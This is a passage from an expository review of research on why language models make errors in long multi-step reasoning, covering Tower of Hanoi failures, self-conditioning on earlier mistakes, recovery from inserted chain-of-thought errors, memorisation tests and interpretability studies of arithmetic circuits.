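The position of the first mistake is harder to reconcile with either curve. Solving the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi begins with moving the top seven discs to the spare peg, which is a seven-disc puzzle with 127 moves. According to Shojaee and colleagues, models solved over half of the puzzles that took about 100 moves. They should therefore get through the first 100 or so moves of the eight-disc puzzle at least half the time, but their first mistake typically came by move 50.

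Claude also failed before move 50 on some attempts with 12 discs, yet got past move 100 with 10. The opening moves take the same work however many discs lie underneath. If Claude is more likely to get them wrong in a larger puzzle, its error rate must depend on something besides the number of moves it has already made.

The model may fill its context with failed attempts before it starts on the final list. Or it may change its method when a puzzle looks long, for example by writing out a familiar pattern without keeping track of the pegs. The drop in thinking on large puzzles fits the second explanation. The model would then be choosing the wrong method, as Claude did when it failed to search in Sotala's sliding puzzle.

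*BeyondBench* (2025) includes one transcript in which Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs. Its first illegal move was the 23rd, which put disc 5 on the smaller disc 3. More invalid moves followed, and the output declared the puzzle finished after 63 moves, the correct number for six discs.

Such errors may come from choosing a wrong move or from losing track of the discs. *LEAD* (2026) describes a design in which the prompt supplies the strategy and the model writes the new position after each move. The written positions would show whether the model chose a bad move or made a sensible move from a position it had recorded wrongly.

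The newest models in any of these Tower of Hanoi tests date from 2025. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect results on the ARC-AGI-3 games make it unlikely that the leading models of late 2026 would still fail with eight discs. But those results don't show how many discs the models could handle, or whether their accuracy would again fall so steeply.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether one error makes the next more likely. Its task requires no planning, and the model only has to carry out steps using information it is given. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

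Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models that answered without thinking, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on.

The researchers considered two explanations. A longer conversation might be harder to process, or the model might be reacting to its own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The conversation before turn 100 was therefore always the same length, but contained anywhere from no errors to many.

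Both explanations were partly right. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters hardly declined. But all of these models, including the largest, did worse as the history contained more wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

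So the p<sup>n</sup> model is wrong to assume that errors at different steps are independent in these systems. An early mistake may be random, but later ones have a systematic cause, because the model imitates its earlier mistakes. Accuracy therefore falls faster than p<sup>n</sup> even though the model never stops using the right method. This imitation is a learned pattern, like the shortcuts in the altered puzzles, but here the misleading cue comes from the model's own output.

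Earlier mistakes didn't make Qwen3 models less accurate when thinking was turned on. At turn 100, the models were as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards right answers rather than likely continuations. The models' thinking from earlier turns was also removed from the conversation, which may have helped by making them work out each turn afresh.

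The researchers then gave the leading models of 2025 many words at once and looked for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The last column assumes a constant error rate. On that assumption, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in the error rate per step separates a model that can handle 120 steps from one that can handle over 2,000. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle more than six words.

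Sinha and colleagues interpret the collapse in accuracy that Apple reported in the same way. They argue that models begin a long puzzle correctly, so they must have the right plan, and fail later because they carry it out badly. This is plausible for much of the decline, though it doesn't explain why the first mistake comes so early in larger puzzles. Adding numbers is also less demanding than moving discs, because each move in Tower of Hanoi depends on all the moves before it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model can add a list in any order or in separate groups.

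### Recovering from a mistake

The p<sup>n</sup> model also assumes that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Several studies from 2026 test this by inserting a mistake into a chain of thought and letting the language model continue.

The largest study is *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers took 600 competition problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved, and cut each model's chain of thought at five points between 10% and 90% of its length. At each cut they made one of seven changes. Some added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia, and one only reworded the chain. The model then finished the problem eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five answers were right.

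In most cases the models nearly always recovered. The smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. An inserted mistake usually made the rest of the chain about 10% to 30% longer, although one model wrote nearly five times as much.

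Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the text. When the strong model QwQ-32B continued chains started by the smallest model, it was robust on 97% of the problems. The smallest model was robust on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's chains, hardly better than with its own.

The models often reacted to a change by expressing doubt, for example by writing "Wait". About 15% of sentences in an ordinary chain expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most of the changes. Rewording the chain instead halved the share, even in the part that the model wrote afterwards, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts.

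This is hard to explain under the strict version of noisy reasoning, because the reworded chains had the same content and left the same work to do. Self-checking seems to depend partly on the style of the preceding text. On a set of logic problems, von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" right after each change. This improved results by 20 percentage points when the change was an unrelated train of thought inserted near the start, but by less than one point when it was a wrong step.

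According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a model may ignore a wrong step in its reasoning, correct it or follow it. In one example, the inserted step was that A is left of B and B is left of C, so A must be to the right of C. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed this step and gave a wrong order. If a model ignores a wrong step and still gets the answer right, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer after an error is inserted into their chain of thought. A model can therefore write more steps than have to be correct for it to reach the right answer.

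#### Inserted mistakes and natural ones

These results probably make recovery look easier than it is. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and a different model wrote the wrong steps. A model may notice another model's mistake more easily than its own, which it made because the step seemed right. Some of the inserted steps may also have been correct. The step they print as an example of a wrong one only restates the problem correctly: putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number adds 500 to it, and the result is 12 less than nine times the number.

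Models recover much less reliably from failures that arise in their own reasoning. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that, on a set of 500 MATH problems, reasoning models still reached the right answer after 41% of these failures, compared with 18% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, ordinary models recovered more often than reasoning models. When there was no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time.

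Correcting 41% of mistakes would raise accuracy from 36% to 55% on a 50-step problem with a 2% error rate per step. That is a large improvement, but far from the near-perfect recovery in the experiments with inserted mistakes. Harder problems and different models may explain part of the gap. A fairer comparison would put a model's own earlier wrong steps back into its chain of thought and measure how often it detected them.

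## Controlled training and internal mechanisms

When researchers test a commercial model, they rarely know what its training data contained, and its answers don't show how it produced them. Some avoid the first problem by training their own models on computer-generated puzzles. Others study models whose weights are public, changing one part of the model at a time to see how the answer changes. Most of this work uses small models or artificial tasks, which limits what it can show about the leading models.

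### Knights and Knaves

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that both of them are knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight and his statement would be true. But that statement can't be true if Ann is a knave, so Ann must be a knight and Ben a knave. If Ben instead says that at least one of them is a knave, the answer reverses, although the reasoning is much the same.

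Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used these puzzles because a program can generate, solve and alter as many as an experimenter needs. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model; that is, they trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples. Most training sets had 1,000 puzzles, all with the same number of people. Some runs used only puzzles and answers, and others also included worked solutions.

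The researchers then made a small change to each training puzzle and checked whether the model could still solve it. Their memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio),

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. If a model solves 95 of 100 training puzzles but only 45 of those after the change, its score is (95 − 45)/100, or 50%.

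Fine-tuned models solved nearly all of the easier training puzzles, and their memorisation scores reached about 50% on puzzles with eight people. Random slips would also raise the score, but only to an average of at most 25%. If a model solves the original and changed versions of a puzzle independently, each with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which peaks at 25%. So a score of 50% is good evidence of memorisation, provided the changed puzzles are as hard as the originals. The scores were also generally lower on puzzles that the models hadn't trained on.

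Changing a statement lowered accuracy more than rewording the puzzle did. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the puzzle said that knights always lie and knaves tell the truth. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models ignored this reversal because they associate knights with honesty. If so, the high memorisation score on this test (about 80% for Llama) partly reflects that association, because a model that relied on the usual meaning of "knight" would fail even if it had memorised no puzzles.

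#### Progress on new puzzles

The same training made the models better at new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini initially solved almost no eight-person puzzles. After training on 10,000 of them with answers but no worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones. Guessing all eight roles would succeed once in 256 tries. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible eight-person puzzles, so its training can't have included more than a tiny fraction of them.

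Training on puzzles of one size usually also helped with smaller and larger ones. As training continued, models failed changed versions of a smaller share of the training puzzles they had solved, even though the memorisation score rose. This is possible because the score also depends on accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 100% while the share of solved puzzles that models fail after a change drops from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 32% to 50%.

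Xie and colleagues looked for signs of this learning inside Llama using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. At the best layers, the probe separated true statements about a puzzle from false ones almost perfectly. That score is weak evidence by itself, because they measured it on the same 400 statements used to fit the probe, and each statement came with thousands of internal values. But the same kind of probe did much worse on the original Llama, so fine-tuning had changed how Llama represented the puzzles.

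They also trained models on wrong answers. Llama improved at new puzzles even when every answer in its training set was wrong, which memorising those answers can't explain. Each wrong answer had at least one role reversed, and the researchers suggest that the model learned from the roles that were still correct. But if every number of reversals was equally likely, an average of three of the five roles in a five-person answer would be wrong. Even then, the answers would correctly show whether two people were of the same kind for 60% of pairs, so they would still contain some information about how the roles fit together. Llama may also have learned how to set out an answer.

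GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when trained on five-person puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it got worse at smaller puzzles. It did improve when at most half the answers were wrong. When trained on worked solutions, it improved even if every solution contained an incorrect step, though more slowly than with correct solutions. Shuffling the steps did more harm than changing one of them.

The researchers fitted classifiers to the text of three-person puzzles and their solutions to predict which training puzzles a model would still solve after a change. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini trained on answers alone and 0.79 when it had trained on worked solutions. If every puzzle had the same chance of a random slip, no classifier could do better than 0.5. Something about the puzzles must therefore have affected which ones the model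 solved consistently, but much of the variation remains unexplained.

### From easy problems to hard ones

If a model solves easy problems with a general procedure, training on them should lower its per-step error rate and so help with harder problems. Shortcuts learned from easy problems might not carry over. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether training on easy problems improves accuracy on harder ones.

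Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. They sorted questions by school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and other measures, then tested models on the hard questions. They compared the benefit of easy examples with that of hard ones:

share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

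Each term is the model's accuracy on the hard questions when it is given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If a model scores 40% with no examples, 55% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

Llama-2-70B usually recovered between 70% and 100%, often with ten or fewer examples in its prompt. It recovered less when the examples were far easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% and third-grade examples 57%. Ten examples can hardly teach a model college science, and Hase and colleagues think they mainly bring out knowledge the model already has. The result therefore supports the claim that easy examples can draw out an ability more than it supports the claim that models learn general procedures from them.

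In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the mathematics model Llemma on only the three easiest levels of MATH. The larger Llemma scored 32.2% on the full test, compared with 35.4% when it trained on all five levels. The two hardest levels make up a little over half of the test, so if the whole difference came from them, accuracy on those levels would be about 6 points lower. They got better results by training a second model to judge solutions. The judge learned only from easy problems but could still pick out good solutions to hard ones. Reinforcement learning with such a judge could beat ordinary training on all five levels.

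#### Difficulty as models experience it

In November 2025, a study of ten difficulty levels found much less generalisation. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that people's judgements are a poor guide to what models find hard. They collected the answers of thousands of models to questions from six benchmarks and estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, a method from educational testing:

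P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>).

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%. The researchers estimated θ and b from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then divided each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty.

Seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on one difficulty group at a time and tested on the others. Their gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. A model trained on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects, did well on nearby groups but much worse on the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern varied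 by benchmark. On GSM8K, the Qwen models generalised moderately, but the Llama models generalised little.

The studies conflict partly because they defined "hard" differently. Human measures of difficulty had little relation to the new estimates, so a set that people consider hard probably contains many questions that are easy for models. Training on easy questions can then seem to carry over further than it does. Earlier studies also used only two or three levels of difficulty, which tends to hide a gradual decline.

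The comparisons differ too. Hase and colleagues asked how much of the benefit of training on hard examples a model would get from training on easy ones, while Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the model before fine-tuning. If training on hard examples raises a score by only one point, training on easy ones can provide most of that benefit and still barely improve the model.

Some of the decline on the hardest groups may come from faulty questions. GSM8K's makers estimated that nearly 2% of its problems are faulty. Most models will fail these problems, so they will fall in the hardest tenth and could make up almost a fifth of it. The researchers also limited answers to 256 tokens, which could cut off long solutions.

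The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (February 2026) found that training on small planning-style problems helped with larger ones under every method it tried except plain fine-tuning on solutions, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning generalised best. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that a small model scored 29.0% on level 4 of MATH after reinforcement learning on the three easier levels, compared with 24.9% after training on all five. The narrow generalisation in the 2025 study may therefore result partly from how the models were trained, and it may not hold for reasoning models.

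By the new difficulty estimates, GSM8K problems with more steps tended to be harder for language models, as the p<sup>n</sup> model of noisy reasoning predicts. On MATH, problems with more steps had a slight tendency to be easier. The listed steps may vary in size, but their number clearly isn't the main reason competition problems are hard for models.

### A small model trained from scratch

When researchers fine-tune a model, they may not know what it had already learned. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training a model the size of GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, entirely on generated school maths problems. A typical problem describes how the numbers of classrooms, backpacks and other objects at several schools depend on one another, then asks for one of those numbers. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic is modulo 23,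 which means that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23.

The problems had far too many solution patterns for the model to memorise. Even the medium ones, which took up to 15 operations, had at least 7 billion patterns, and the team kept the test patterns separate from the training patterns. The model still solved 99% of new problems of the same length and most problems longer than any it had seen. The table compares its accuracy with what the p<sup>n</sup> model predicts from the score at 15 operations.

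| Operations | Accuracy | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (longest in training) | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| 21 | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 22 | 84.2% | 99.0% |
| 23 | 77.9% | 98.9% |

The implied error rate per operation rises from about 0.05% on problems with 15 operations to 1.1% on problems with 23, so a constant rate of slips can't explain the failures. The model also solved problems in ways that stored solution patterns can't account for. This is partial generalisation in a case where contamination is impossible. What the model learned extends beyond its training examples but becomes less reliable the further a problem is from them.

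#### Planning before writing

The model almost always wrote the shortest solution, leaving out quantities it didn't need. To do this, it must work out which quantities matter before it reaches them. Ye and colleagues used probes to look for this planning. They froze the model, added the name of a quantity to the input, and trained a small classifier to read six facts from the last layer. These included whether the quantity was necessary for the answer, whether the model had already computed it, and whether it could be computed next.

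After the model had read the question but before it wrote anything, the probe could identify the necessary quantities with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on those with 23. Probes on an untrained network were much less accurate, so the probe's accuracy depended partly on what the model had learned. The model also represented which quantities depended on which, even for those irrelevant to the question, although the training solutions didn't require this.

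The probes also helped explain mistakes. On one set of altered questions, the model sometimes reached the right answer but computed quantities it didn't need. On questions requiring 15 operations, the probe had already marked 68% of these quantities as necessary before the model began writing its solution. These errors were in the plan, so random word choice during writing couldn't have caused them.

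Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in wrong solutions. On problems with 23 operations, a probe for whether a quantity was both necessary and ready to compute was right 98.7% of the time overall, but only 42.5% of the time at the first mistake in a wrong solution. This probe might have detected what the model was about to write rather than an earlier planning error, so the result about unnecessary quantities is stronger.

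The researchers call these mistakes systematic, which rules out random slips in word choice. The mistakes could still come from a general procedure rather than a shortcut. If that procedure went wrong inside the network before the model wrote its first word, repeating the question would produce the same mistake.

The number of layers mattered more than the size of the network. On the longest problems in a harder set, which had 32 operations, a model with four wide layers solved 27%, while a model half its size with 20 narrow layers solved 87%. Deeper layers were better at identifying necessary quantities that were many steps from the question. This suggests that the network traced dependencies back layer by layer, so it could fail on a long chain of them even when each step was easy.

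Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to large models. They do report that GPT-4 made similar mistakes on these problems, such as trying to compute a quantity too early, but nobody outside OpenAI could probe its internal states. Their problems also have a fixed format and require no everyday knowledge, so they test only some of the skills needed for school problems.

### How a language model adds and subtracts

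A chain of thought breaks a problem into small operations, but the model still has to carry out each one inside the network. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four openly available models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. The models had 6 to 70 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic.

These models consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP transforms the information at each position. To find the parts that matter, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on 226 − 68, replacing the activity of one part with the saved version. If the part matters, the correct answer, 158, should become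 less likely, and 38, the answer to the other problem, should become more likely. They measured the effect as

½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)],

where P is a probability before the replacement and P* is the probability after it.

In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the middle and later MLPs produced the answer. Together, these parts form a circuit, the set of components that carries out a task. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. They used only problems that the model normally got right, so this figure applies only to how it succeeds.

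#### From many neurons to one answer

About 200 neurons per layer did most of the circuit's computation. Many responded to simple patterns. One neuron was active in subtraction problems when the result lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a little more likely. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers classified 91% of the important neurons into types like these, which they call heuristics.

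Groups of neurons can identify the answer together, so no single neuron has to. Suppose one group raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another of results that end in 8, and a third of results below 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three. The model adds up the contributions to each possible answer, and the correct one usually has the highest total.

To check that these neurons caused the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems that fitted that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Several types support each answer, so the model can usually still answer correctly without one of them. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 most relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it far less.

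It is less clear why Llama got some problems wrong. On average, those problems had more matching heuristics than the ones it got right, but slightly less total support for the correct answer. This comparison used only 50 problems of each kind. If the result holds, arithmetic errors happen when the support is too weak for a particular pair of numbers, so the same calculation should tend to go wrong whenever it appears. That would fit the finding that a few input values caused most of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors on one school problem.

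The published abstract of *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, from the ICLR conference in 2025, concludes that models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Another account describes something closer to an algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that a model represents a number a partly by its size and partly by pairs of values

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

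Each pair works like the hand of a clock that goes round once every T numbers. The clock with T = 10 gives the last digit, and the clock with T = 100 gives the last two. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding the angles of their hands. Nikankin and colleagues think these wave-like features are only part of the mechanism. Both accounts can be right, since a neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could get its input from the clock with T = 10.

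Both accounts depend on how a model divides numbers into tokens. Llama-3 treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers. A model that receives digits separately could learn a method more like column addition. Word problems also require the model to choose the operation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that models first form an abstract representation of the operation and then compute the result, whatever the wording. If so, the arithmetic heuristics explain calculation errors better than they explain a wrong choice of method.

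### Are combined heuristics a shortcut?

Llama has 3,200 important neurons for addition across 16 layers, far fewer than the about 500,000 sums with a result of at most 1,000. The model must therefore reuse the same neurons for many sums. Together, these neurons let it answer sums it may never have seen, which is a form of generalisation.

They also don't fit the usual meaning of a shortcut. A shortcut such as multiplying whenever a problem mentions a discount relies on a feature that is often misleading, whereas a range such as 150 to 180 is a true but incomplete description of the answer. To respond to that range, a neuron must receive some approximate version of the calculation, which means the network has already done part of the subtraction.

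This set of rules covers only a limited range of numbers, whereas an algorithm such as column addition has a fixed description that works for inputs of any size. Rules for results between 150 and 180 don't help with 30-digit numbers. But a model that writes a chain of thought can split a long sum into short ones and reuse the same heuristics for each. This would be a noisy general procedure, like repeated letter shifts in a cipher, but its errors would also depend on which numbers came up.

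One critic of the broader hypothesis that everything a network does is a combination of heuristics pointed out that a computer isn't simple to understand even though its logic gates are. The critic suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others or pass on no more than 30 bits of information. The hypothesis's author preferred to wait for more experiments before committing to such limits.

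The author also accepted that the evidence could be biased, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures. This applies to the arithmetic study, where the researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking at the neurons. But their experiments with switching neurons off show that these neurons matter for the answers, even if their labels for the heuristics are incomplete or another description would fit the neurons better.

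### Learning wrong answers without losing the right ones

A model can also memorise and compute at the same time on the same question. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the training examples a random wrong answer. A model had to memorise these examples to fit them. The researchers then looked for traces of the correct answer inside the network.

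The model first learned to add. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct result for nearly all of the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. It later memorised those wrong answers but remained almost perfect on new sums.

Even then, the model kept computing the correct result. Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped at an earlier layer. Near the end of the network, the model would have given the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. By the final layer, it gave the memorised digit almost every time.

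In the second task, the memorised answers partly depended on the computation. A question might ask for the crush of Adam's mentor. The model has to work out that the mentor is Drew, then that Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers removed the information about Drew from inside the network, memorised wrong answers became less likely, even though the model could have linked them directly to the question without using Drew. The effect was smaller than on correctly answered questions.

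The researchers traced one memorised error in the addition model to its neurons. The correct answer to 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data gave 6108. One neuron normally responded strongly to results between 7,000 and 9,000. After memorisation it still did, except on this sum, where its activity dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers restored the neurons' earlier activity in the higher layers, the model largely stopped giving the memorised answers but still added new numbers correctly.

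This may explain why a model might recite a familiar answer but solve a slightly changed version of the question. If the change disrupts the memory, the model may output the result of its computation instead. The Knights and Knaves models often failed after a change, though, so the underlying computation has to be good enough. The experiment used models with only four to eight layers, and at most 10% of the answers were wrong. Du and colleagues point out that generalisation would eventually break down with more errors, and that they didn't study models that write out their reasoning.

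### Inside reasoning models

Long chains of thought make this kind of analysis much harder. A circuit for 226 − 68 explains how a model produces one token, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens as it chooses a method, checks it and sometimes starts again. The cause of a mistake may also be far back in the chain.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) argues that a model can still hold information about the solution when its written reasoning goes wrong. It also describes probes that use a model's internal activity to predict whether an intermediate step is correct. If a model represents its own mistakes but doesn't act on them, training could improve its self-correction without teaching it a new method. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may be unable to use it.

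A model may also know each part of an answer without being able to combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies questions like the one about Adam's mentor and traces failures on unfamiliar second steps to a mismatch between the layers that represent the needed information and the layers that reason with it. Such a failure would recur every time the model tried to answer directly. Writing down the intermediate name could avoid it, because the model could then start the second step from its first layer.
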